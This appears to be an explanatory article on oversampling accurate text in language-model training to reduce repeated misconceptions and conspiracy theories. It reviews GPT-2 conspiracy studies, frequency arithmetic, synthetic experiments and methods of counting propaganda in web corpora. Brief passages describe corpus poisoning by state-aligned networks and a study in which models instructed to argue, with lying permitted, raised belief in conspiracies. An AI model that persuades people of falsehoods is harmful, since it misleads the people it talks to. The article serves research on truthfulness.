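# Oversampling truthful text to reduce false and harmful output from language models

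## What it means to oversample truthful text, and where the idea came from

Oversampling truthful text is a proposed way to train a language model to repeat fewer common falsehoods. Developers leave the false text in the training data and either add accurate text on the same topics or train more often on the accurate text they already have. The model should then be less likely to output the false statements. Three computer scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed the idea in 2021, near the end of a paper on conspiracy theories, but did not test it.

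"Truthful text" here means text that states or supports what the best available evidence shows about a claim. False text presents a false claim as true, so an article that quotes such a claim in order to reject it is not false text.

### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage $x$ made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

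$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues used this factorisation to build GPT-2, the OpenAI model that the Santa Barbara group later examined. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in real text. This reduces the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text, where $\hat p$ is the model's estimate of the probability. That average doesn't measure whether the text is true, so if most passages that begin with a smashed mirror go on to seven years of bad luck, a model that fits the text well will give that continuation a high probability.

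The choice of training text matters a good deal. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues gathered web pages from Reddit links that had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval. This left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They treated karma as a rough sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or just funny, which doesn't mean the page was accurate. They also removed every Wikipedia page, because many of their test sets drew on Wikipedia.

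GPT-2 was trained in a single stage, but current models go through several. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released all of the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of next-token prediction: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and reference works; mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen mainly to improve mathematics, code and question answering; and then a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training follows, with fine-tuning on example answers, further tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of labelling. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, defines mid-training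 as continued pretraining aimed at particular capabilities, and the model's developers kept changing the data mixture within that stage, raising knowledge data from 10.5% to 14.2% and cutting replayed pretraining text from 13% to 9%.

Developers rarely use their collected text in the proportions in which they found it. They give each source a mixture weight, the factor by which they sample it more or less often than its natural share. Ettinger and colleagues started from a pool of over 9 trillion tokens and drew a training mixture of about 6 trillion. Within each topic of web text they sorted pages by a quality score and repeated the better ones, up to a limit of seven times. One of their illustrative schedules discards the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. Mechanically, that is all "sampling a source more often" amounts to: the same documents come round again, and each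 pass adjusts the parameters a little further in their direction. (Adding new documents of the same kind raises their share too, without the repetition.)

Oversampling truthful text also changes how often a model sees certain documents in training, but it selects them for accuracy rather than general quality. The two surely correlate, but a fluent, well-organised page arguing that NASA staged the Moon landings could score well for quality despite being false.

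### Copied falsehoods and invented ones

A language model can output something false for at least two quite different reasons, and the method addresses only one of them directly.

Language models produce some falsehoods by copying them from their training text. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called these "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that have a high likelihood under the training text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of Thomas Edison inventing the light bulb, a claim that appears often enough in training data for models to repeat it. Lin and colleagues contrasted such falsehoods with errors caused by a failure to learn. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643, an error it did not copy from its training text.

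A larger model fits its training text better, so it should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more misconceptions. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions on which some people hold false beliefs and found roughly this pattern in the models of 2021. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. They had screened many of the questions against GPT-3, which could have biased the test against large models in general, but they had not screened them against GPT-Neo/J. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those versions. These results make copying from the training text the most likely explanation for much of the effect, though Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out every other weakness.

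Models invent other falsehoods instead of copying them from their training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a large open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors would arise even if every sentence of the training text were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a birthday once or never has little basis for predicting it, and a model whose probabilities match its training text will still spread some probability over plausible dates. Their bound is, roughly, that the rate of invention after pretraining is at least the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts.

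Oversampling might help a model learn any single fact of this kind. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts mention it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) traces one class of persistent error to two causes, information missing from the training data and information that is present but "underlearned", and repetition could plausibly help with the second. But there are too many such facts for a developer to write extra text about all of them, while there are far fewer popular misconceptions.

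Copied falsehoods are also arguably the more serious problem for public belief, because everyone who asks gets the same one. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of persuasion and deception by language models, argues that invented errors are scattered at random and so are less likely to produce misconceptions across a whole society.

### The 2021 study

Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) made the proposal in *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*. They defined a conspiracy theory as the belief that someone is hiding the truth about an event from the public, held despite a more probable explanation. They preferred to intervene early, in the training data, partly because they expected conspiracy theories to be hard to catch once a model had produced them. Hate speech often contains telltale words that a filter can look for, but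 conspiracy theories share no vocabulary, and a reader often cannot recognise one without knowing the subject.

They wanted to know how readily GPT-2 would present conspiracy theories as fact. To find topics, they collected 257 pages from Wikipedia's conspiracy theory categories and asked ten paid workers per topic whether they had heard of a conspiracy theory about it. At least six workers said yes for each of seventeen topics, including the Holocaust, 9/11, the Moon landing, climate change, Area 51 and the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

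For each topic they wrote a short neutral opening. The one for Flat Earth was "The Earth is", because "Flat Earth is" would have revealed the topic. At each model setting, GPT-2 then produced twenty continuations of fifty tokens for each prompt, 340 in total.

Seven workers judged whether each text affirmed a theory, using a reference passage that described the known theories on the topic. "The Earth is flat" counted, but a sentence calling the flat Earth a conspiracy theory did not. Each yes added a point and each no took one away. Texts with two or more points, which required at least five yeses, went to the researchers for a second check. Because the researchers checked only those texts, they could remove false positives but not find texts the workers had missed, so the resulting percentages are probably too low.

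At the default settings, nearly 10% of the continuations from GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) affirmed a conspiracy theory, compared with about half that for GPT-2 Medium (345 million) and a little over 1% for GPT-2 Small (117 million). These percentages correspond to roughly 33, 17 and 4 texts out of 340.

Levy and colleagues attribute the trend to memorisation, because a smaller model can retain less of its training text. This fits the size result in TruthfulQA. But the trend could also arise because smaller models write less coherently, and rambling text doesn't affirm anything. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of four sizes what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest gave a true but useless answer, and the largest repeated the superstition that it brings bad luck.

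The second experiment varied temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at $T=1$ would have probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16 at $T=0.25$. Lowering the temperature therefore favors the tokens that were already most probable. As Levy and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.25, GPT-2 Large generally affirmed more conspiracy theories. The increase was concentrated in six topics: UFOs, 9/11, the Holocaust, the flat Earth, the Illuminati and the Moon landing. For these topics, the conspiracy theory was apparently among the model's more probable continuations, not an improbable one picked by chance.

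The one exception was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. There, the share dropped slightly. Levy and colleagues suggest that, on some topics, other memorised material was more probable than the theory. That may be right, but greedy decoding returns the same text every time for a given prompt, so this result rests on at most seventeen distinct texts, and I would not be surprised if the drop were due to chance.

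None of this shows directly that the theories came from the training data, which Levy and colleagues did not have. For indirect evidence, they had GPT-2 complete the phrase "The conspiracy theory is that" thousands of times and compared each completion with the first page of Google results for it. At lower temperatures, theories the model gave higher probability overlapped more with text on the web, and this relationship was weaker in smaller models. This supports the view that the model copied the theories rather than inventing them, although the Google results were only a substitute for a dataset collected years earlier.

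These numbers come from GPT-2, which had no post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces the repetition of misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so 10% is not a reliable estimate for a current chatbot.

### Three proposals, one of them oversampling

Levy and colleagues closed with three ways to reduce the problem during training. They left out temperature because users can often change it.

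The first was to keep harmful text out of the training set, for instance by collecting text only from reliable sources. They thought this would be laborious and likely to produce smaller datasets and weaker models. Someone also has to decide which data is good. The third was to use smaller models, which they acknowledged would be less fluent. Developers have since moved decisively toward larger models.

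The second proposal was oversampling, in which developers add a second dataset of accurate text about conspiracy topics so that the data contains "a much larger proportion of factually correct data" on those topics than of the theories themselves. Levy and colleagues expected this to make a model less likely to produce the theories, but not to rule them out. They said developers should do this for every conspiracy-related topic, not just the famous ones, which requires finding those topics first. They also suggested combining oversampling with a smaller model.

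Unlike the other two options, oversampling might reduce the harm from conspiracy theories without removing a model's knowledge of them, because it surrounds the text about them with accurate text. Removing that text risks removing the knowledge too. Earlier in the paper, Levy and colleagues say they want models to have some of this knowledge, since conspiracy theories are part of language and culture and a model has to recognise them when it answers people who believe them. In their account, the harm begins when a model fails to recognise a theory as a theory and writes as if it were true.

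*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since studied the use they had in mind, for theories that are still taking shape. The same knowledge can be used just as well to promote conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. When the prompts permitted lying, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Oversampling is meant to change what a model affirms when nobody has told it which side to take, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to stop a model instructed to persuade.

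Levy and colleagues offered no evidence that oversampling does even the first of these. They trained no model on a rebalanced mixture and named no ratio beyond "much larger". They also could not say how much true and false text GPT-2 had seen on any of the seventeen topics. Radford and colleagues had removed Wikipedia, an obvious source of accurate text on all of them, from the training data, but the study contains no comparison that would show whether this contributed to the flat-Earth output.

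## How the balance of true and false text shapes a model's answers

Levy and colleagues asked for a "much larger" proportion of accurate text but gave no number. Arithmetic can show how different proportions would affect a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text. Real models differ from this one in several ways, but next-token training moves them toward it, so it is a sensible starting point.

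### A model that reproduces frequencies

Suppose the training data contains $F$ passages that affirm a false claim and $T$ passages that state the truth, and developers sample the truthful passages $w$ times as often as the false ones. A fraction $f=F/(F+wT)$ of what the model sees on this claim is then false. If the model gives the false version a probability of $q$ and the true version $1-q$, its average loss on these passages is

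$$-f\log q-(1-f)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q=f$. The model that fits the text best therefore affirms the claim as often as the weighted text does:

$$\text{false share}=\frac{F}{F+wT}$$

Passages that take no side on the claim drop out of the calculation.

Take an invented example with 6,000 false passages and 4,000 truthful ones. With no extra weight ($w=1$), the false share is 60%. It falls to 33% at $w=3$ and 13% at $w=10$. Getting down to 5% takes a weight of 28.5, at which point the 4,000 truthful passages count as 114,000. No weight brings the share to zero. The returns also shrink quickly: tripling the weight from 1 to 3 removes 27 percentage points, tripling it again removes 19, and a third tripling removes 9. (In this formula, adding 8,000 new truthful passages does the same as setting $w=3$.)

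The share of false text equals the rate of false output only at a temperature of 1, because lower temperatures favor whichever version is already more probable. At a temperature of 0.25, a 33% share of false text produces 6% false output if the choice depends on a single token, while a share above 50% produces a rate of false output higher than the share itself. So at low temperatures, it matters a good deal whether more than half of the text is true.

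### Evidence that frequency causes the answer

Models recall common facts better than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six saved stages of an earlier OLMo model and found that the probability of correct recall rose roughly in line with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. The pattern appeared early in training and held across languages. But frequency doesn't fully determine recall. In *LMEnt* (2025), models forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in a stretch of training, and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

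A correlation of this kind could also arise if common facts were easier to learn for some other reason. Changing the counts and retraining the model would test this directly, but Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) considered that too expensive. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, they estimated the effect from existing data instead. They drew a graph of which variables could influence which, worked out what to hold constant, and compared closely matched cases. Their 32 models were BERT-type models, which fill in a blank in a sentence rather than continue a text.

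For each subject, such as Barack Obama, Elazar and colleagues compared the word that most often shared a sentence with it in the training data to the second most frequent one. Appearing most often with the subject raised a word's chance of being BERT-base's answer by 18.5 percentage points. Appearing most often with the phrasing ("was born in") raised it by 12.4 points, and the presence of the exact sentence in the training data raised it by only 3 points. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the answers, which the researchers acknowledge nobody can test.

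This supports the basic premise of oversampling, that the counts matter. But the strongest effect came from words appearing together, whatever the sentence said about them. One of the prompts that Elazar and colleagues list is "Paris is not the capital of", which the model completed with "France". An article that denies a link between vaccines and autism still puts the two words together. Larger models handle negation much better than BERT did, so the problem may be small today, but it is a reason to count passages by what they assert rather than by which words they contain.

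### The same claim in different contexts

The formula gives a model one false share per claim. But a language model's probabilities depend on context, so the false share for the same claim can be low after an encyclopedic opening and high after a forum post.

Suppose the 10,000 passages in the invented example come from two kinds of source. Neutral reference text contains 1,000 false passages and 3,500 true ones, while forum posts contain 5,000 false and 500 true. Developers will find it easiest to oversample the neutral text, because that is where most of the accurate passages are. If the model treats the two kinds of text separately, the false shares come out as follows:

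| Weighting | Neutral text | Forum text | All text together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 91% | 60% |
| Neutral truthful text × 10 | 3% | 91% | 14% |
| All truthful text × 10 | 3% | 50% | 13% |

Weighting the neutral text tenfold nearly solves the problem for someone who asks in neutral prose but doesn't help someone who writes like a forum poster. The overall share doesn't show this difference, because it is almost the same in the last two rows (14% and 13%) even though the forum share differs by 41 points. Reducing the forum share to 5% would require giving the 500 true forum posts a weight of 190, so writing new ones would probably make more sense.

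There are good reasons to think that models separate contexts in roughly this way. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas imagines an encyclopedia whose authors hold conflicting beliefs, with each article written by one author. A model trained on the whole encyclopedia does not learn a single consistent set of beliefs. But it can infer from an article's opening what kind of author wrote it and continue with that author's beliefs, because doing so predicts the text better.

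*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The model completed simple factual sentences about which language a person speaks, after either two true sentences of the same kind or two false ones. Although the model had the fact available in both cases, the false sentences cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5.

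Still, the table's complete separation of neutral and forum text is surely too strong an assumption. The same parameters produce both, so training on one should change how the model writes the other to some extent. The size of that change depends on what the model has learned that the two have in common.

### Scattered errors and coherent ones

The arithmetic also accounts only for the number of true and false passages, but other differences between them may matter. True statements tend to fit together, so training might favor them even when false ones are equally common. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with mathematics, where it is easy to control exactly what is false.

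The main dataset contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. In one version of the data the errors were scattered, with a random slip that differed from problem to problem. In the other they were coherent: every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each version and measured how much probability the correct solution held against every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced:

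$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score exactly 50%.

In models of 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59.0% of the probability when errors were scattered, and 59.4% on a second dataset built differently. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, it got 48.8%. This was just under 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings get more probability. Where the lengths were equal, the figure was 49.3%. So training gave the correct answer a modest advantage over scattered errors and none over a coherent false rule. By the formula above, a frequency-matching model would reach 59% if developers sampled the correct solutions about 1.4 times as often as the wrong ones. An advantage of that size isn't much help against a falsehood that outnumbers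 the truth.

The contrast held in larger models of a newer design, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct share was 54–57% against scattered errors and 49–51% against the coherent rule. It did not hold in the smallest models, with 3.5 to 26 million parameters, which showed no advantage for the correct answer on the main dataset even over scattered errors. However, the measure tends to give low values at those sizes. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model that had seen no false solutions put only 64% on the correct one.

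Krestnikov also varied the balance in experiments with the 3.5-million-parameter model. When coherent errors made up 60% of the data, the model found the false answer more probable in 72% of test pairs. When they made up 80%, this rose to 90%. These percentages measure how often the model favored the false answer, not how much probability it gave that answer. A model that gave the false answer a probability of exactly 60% on every problem would favor it in 100% of pairs, so the 72% neither confirms nor contradicts the formula's 60%. The results do show that the model favors the majority answer in most pairs, and in more of them as the majority grows.

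Scattering the errors somewhat reduced the effect of their majority but did not remove it. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct answer 20% of the probability. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

#### Why comparing answers in pairs overstates the preference for truth

Researchers often measure what a model has learned from conflicting data by counting how often it gives one statement a higher probability than another. *Formality is Favored* (2024), which found that models favor formally written sources, used such a score. This method works well enough when a claim has two competing versions, but it is misleading when a wrong answer can take many forms.

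Suppose a model gives the correct answer 50% probability and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 5%, so the correct one wins every pairwise comparison, but the model is still wrong half the time. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution won 87.4% of pairs against scattered errors but had only 59.0% of the probability. The pairwise score thus overstated a 9-point advantage over chance as 37 points. The two measures roughly agree when errors follow a coherent rule, because the rule produces only one wrong answer per problem.

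The same mistake had affected the first version of Krestnikov's own paper, where Krestnikov argued that training favors whichever set of answers has the shorter description, as a good compression program would. The main evidence was that the correct answer's win rate rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. But the share of probability on the correct answer had hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%). Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that the preference for truth grows with the length of the description a false system needs, that correct answers do worse than chance against coherent errors, and that the advantage over scattered errors appears at every model size.

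The model's preference for the correct answer seems to depend instead on whether it can predict the error. In a further experiment, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. When the training data picked one of them at random, a model with 474 million parameters gave the correct answer 54.9% of the probability. That share fell to 43.4% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the wrong answer, a pattern the model could learn. Krestnikov rightly cautions that the model might have become less sure of the correct answer without moving toward the false system. The correct answer still had 65% of the combined probability of it and the particular wrong answer in the training data.

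In one unexplained exception, the correct answer beat a false rule that altered only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution intact (55.6% to 44.4% at 86 million parameters). Coherence alone evidently doesn't decide the outcome. All of these results come from one author, Krestnikov, who worked mostly with synthetic mathematics and models far smaller than commercial ones, and who makes no claims about commercial models. The one check on natural text used Wikipedia paragraphs with consistently swapped names, so that every "France" became "Japan". The true paragraph won 46–49% of comparisons, which is consistent with the main results in mathematics.

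#### Whether conspiracy theories count as coherent

Krestnikov describes the coherent condition as a controlled version of the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but did not train any models on conspiracy theories. Extending the result to them is an inference, though a fairly natural one. People who write that the Earth is flat repeat much the same account, with the same ice wall and NASA cover-up, so a model that has read some of this text can predict the rest. If these theories behave like the false algebra rule, accurate text about them has no inherent advantage, and whether the model favors it depends entirely on the balance of true and false text in the training data.

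The inference is stronger for some theories than for others. Writers who dispute the official account of Kennedy's assassination agree that there was a cover-up but name several different culprits.

One reason for more optimism is that a flat Earth conflicts with a great deal of ordinary text about time zones, satellites and long-haul flights, whereas the false rule for expanding brackets conflicts with very little else in the training data. Krestnikov found that adding steps that tied the coherent errors to checks in another area of mathematics raised the correct answer's win rate from 47% to 71% at 3.5 million parameters, and from 51% to 60% at 86 million. These are pairwise scores, and the 86-million figure rests on two training runs, so they are at most weak evidence that models favour a coherent falsehood less when the data connects it to facts it contradicts.

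### Models that learn groups of truthful writers

If each claim and each context had its own balance, developers would have to supply truthful text for every one of them. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that they might not have to, because the sources behind the training text may fall into groups. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, write in a similar style and agree on many facts. A model can learn to recognise such a group, which Joshi and colleagues call a persona, from features of the text. It can then write as a member of the group would, even on a subject where it has seen little from that particular source. Under their hypothesis, this can only work if truthful writers have features in common.

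The main experiment used Alpaca, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Researchers fine-tuned it further on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 20%, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers still rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automated judge. Training on false answers instead cut it to 10%. Human graders saw the same pattern, with a rise from 32% to 58%.

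Fine-tuning also improved answers in whole categories that Joshi and colleagues had left out of the training set, including a group of conspiracies, stereotypes, superstitions, myths and misinformation. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. A quarter of the training examples worked as well as all of them, which suggests that the model was learning which of its existing tendencies to follow rather than learning new facts.

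The model may simply have learned to contradict the question, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and, as Joshi and colleagues note, "no" is often the right answer. They checked this with 83 questions from a different set of misconceptions. Training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to these questions only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of more than 10 points on each figure. Training on false answers clearly did affect them, cutting the share to 31%. The evidence that training carries over to other topics is therefore stronger for false answers than for true ones.

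To connect the idea to pretraining, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations from invented sources. Each operator had a right meaning and a wrong one (say, addition and subtraction), and each source had its own tendency to use the right one. In one dataset, some sources were reliable on every operator, forming a truthful group. In the other, each source was reliable on some operators and unreliable on the rest. The researchers then tested each model on the fourth operator for sources it had seen with only the other three. When the data contained a truthful group, the model answered correctly for a reliable source and incorrectly for an unreliable one. Without such a group, there was no clear pattern, and the model answered incorrectly for the most reliable source. The setup favors the hypothesis because every equation had a label identifying its source, which real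 text rarely has.

They could also read both the right and the wrong answer from the model's internal activations, whichever source it was imitating. If large models work the same way, truthful text would change which answer a model gives without erasing the other. Levy and colleagues asked for something similar when they called for models that contain information about conspiracy theories but don't affirm them.

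#### What this predicts for oversampling

Under this hypothesis, whether added truthful text helps on other topics depends partly on its style. If truthful text on vaccines strengthens a general tendency to write as truthful sources do, the model should also become somewhat more truthful about the Moon landing. But if all the added text reads like an encyclopedia, the model may mainly learn that encyclopedic prose is truthful. It would then have an even clearer signal that forum posts are not truthful, and the 91% in the example would not change. Truthful text in the style of a forum would weaken that signal. Joshi and colleagues add that a model could not generalise to contexts in which it had seen no true statements.

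Later work supports parts of this. Ravfogel and colleagues tested a stripped-down version in which style plays no role. Their sequences contained two facts, which were either both right or, with probability $1-\rho$, both random. A model that can tell that the first fact is wrong should stop expecting the right answer to the second, and in the limit of many possible answers this saves

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

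bits per prediction. That is 1 bit when half the sequences are false, and only 0.08 bits when 1% are. Even at 1% a small network learned to separate true sequences from false ones, although it took about 7,500 batches of training to do so and had memorised the facts within 1,000.

In this experiment, "true" means the answer that appears most often in training. For a popular misconception, that could be the false answer, and the mechanism would then favor it until the balance of the text changed. Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this kind of clustering in real text and found that events labeled false appeared together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because the label generally marks an event that an article reports as not having happened, and such a report can be accurate.

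Other studies examine whether models have a general representation of truth that truthful text could strengthen. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers called probes to detect true statements from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, usually worked on others, such as empirical facts or facts about fictional worlds. It failed almost completely when the model was giving a wrong answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so the model does represent something like truth in general. But shifting the activations along this general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while shifting them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. A model can evidently represent truth in general without using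 that representation to choose its output.

Fine-tuning can have effects far beyond its subject. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained on archaic bird names began to write like someone living in the 1800s. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) discusses the hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues alongside the finding that training on insecure code led to misbehavior on unrelated prompts. These cases make it more plausible that a change on one topic could spread through something like a persona. But they involve briefly training finished models on unusual material, and ordinary accurate articles mixed into trillions of tokens may not have a comparable effect. A developer who wants a model to stop affirming a particular theory would be unwise to rely on truthful text about a different one.

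## Choosing the topics and deciding which claims are settled

Truthful text about one theory may do little to reduce false output about another, so developers need a list of the claims they want to cover. For each claim, they also need to know how much true and false text the training data already contains, and whether the evidence is strong enough to call the claim true or false.

### Where the claims come from

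Levy and colleagues took their seventeen topics from Wikipedia's conspiracy theory categories. This is an easy way to start, but only fairly well-known theories get a Wikipedia page, and those categories mostly leave out ordinary misconceptions about medicine or money. Fact-checkers' archives fill some of the gap. An entry usually includes the claim as people were repeating it, a date, a verdict and the evidence. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are spreading, so their archives probably under-represent old misconceptions that nobody argues about any more. Experts can then review the list. A paediatrician, for example, will know vaccine claims that an outsider would miss, and can say which ones do the most harm.

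Developers can't learn from any of this which falsehoods their own model repeats, so they have to sample its output many times. If a model affirms a claim in a fraction $r$ of its answers, the chance of seeing it do so at least once in $n$ answers is $1-(1-r)^n$. At $r=1\%$, twenty continuations (the number Levy and colleagues drew per prompt) would miss the claim 82% of the time. Developers would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it.

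### Splitting a topic into claims

People who think NASA faked the Moon landing make several separate claims about that one topic. They say that the flag waves as if in a wind, that the photographs show no stars, and that the Van Allen radiation belts would have killed the crew. An article stating that twelve people walked on the Moon contradicts their conclusion but answers none of these claims. A model could learn that article thoroughly and still output that the flag is suspicious. Each claim therefore needs its own entry and correction. Here, the corrections are that a horizontal rod held the flag out, that cameras set for a sunlit surface could not pick up stars, and that the crews crossed the belts within hours.

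Each entry also needs several wordings. One person might ask whether NASA faked the Moon landing, while another might ask why NASA faked it, which assumes the claim is true. Wording matters most when the people promoting a claim use their own terms. Lawfare describes how fringe outlets can repeat a narrative in the same specific terms until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it.

A developer who samples only in English could easily miss a falsehood that the model repeats in another language. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about China's leaders and institutions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer came from which language, rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in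 the main local language favored the government more where the press was less free. The second result is only a correlation, and both results concern attitudes more than facts.

### Counting true and false passages

The false share in the previous section depends on how many passages affirm a false claim and how many state the truth. Anyone can count these passages in open collections such as FineWeb, CulturaX and Dolma 3, but only the developer can count them in a closed collection.

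The simplest way to search is by website. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) matched a list of state media web addresses against FineWeb and extracted 118 million articles. Removing duplicates across crawls would cut this to 58 million, but the larger number is the right one here because training on all the crawls includes every copy.

Searching by phrase also finds text that has spread beyond its original site. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for five-word sequences from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, so a low overall percentage can hide a much higher one on the topic that matters.

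Both of these searches, like a simple keyword count, fail to separate passages that assert a false claim from passages that rebut it, so a corpus full of rebuttals would look badly contaminated. Labels for whole websites have a similar problem. The database that Li and colleagues used rates outlets on state control rather than accuracy, so it puts Al Jazeera and Voice of America in the same category as many outlets in authoritarian countries.

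Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* shows how far such a count can mislead. He searched 29.1 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 306 domains that he associated with a pro-Russian network called Pravda, and found almost 2 million documents from 2024 alone. He estimated that only about 2.68% of the matches were hardcore propaganda. Many of the others may have nothing to do with the network. His counts begin in 2013, about ten years before the network's English site, and a third of the documents are in Slovak, the language of a long-established Slovakian daily newspaper also called *Pravda*.

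After the search, a person or a classifier has to read the passages and sort them by whether they affirm the claim, reject it or do neither. Classifiers are not yet very good at this. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested several on search results related to Russian propaganda. A blocklist of known outlets missed most of the documents that supported the propaganda, because mainstream sites carried such content too. The strongest language model reached an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that were right with the share of real cases it found. Smaller models labelled too many documents as supportive, counting documents that were only on the topic as endorsements.

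Developers can correct for a classifier's errors if they label a few hundred passages by hand. Suppose the classifier catches a fraction $s$ of the passages that really affirm a claim and wrongly flags a fraction $r$ of the others. If it flags a fraction $o$ overall, the true fraction is

$$p=\frac{o-r}{s-r}$$

If it flags 2,000 of 10,000 passages, with $s=80\%$ and $r=10\%$, the estimate is about 1,430 affirming passages. The correction becomes unreliable for rare claims, where wrongly flagged passages can outnumber the real ones. Developers then have to repeat the estimate for passages that state the truth and multiply both counts by the mixture weights.

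### Data voids

For some claims, the count will find very little reliable text. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "data void" for a topic that good sources barely cover. The idea comes from research on search engines, which have to return something even when only bad pages are available.

In training, the same thing follows from the formula for the false share, which depends on the ratio of false to true passages and not on their number. Imagine a rumour about a laboratory in a small country, with 60 passages affirming it and 20 correcting it. The false share is 75%, although 80 passages are a negligible part of a corpus of several trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, a void is cheap to fill. Another 1,120 truthful passages would bring the false share down to 5%, whereas the earlier example with 6,000 false passages needed the equivalent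 of 114,000 true ones. (Whether a model learns reliably from so few passages is another matter.)

The harder problem in a void is finding out what is true. Some claims that Alyukov and colleagues tested were so obscure that no one had publicly debunked them. In such cases, writers can truthfully report only what investigators have and have not established.

In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2026), Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues suggest flagging topics that only little-known sites discuss much. They also suggest giving authoritative sources extra weight on sensitive topics, which is close to the 2021 proposal.

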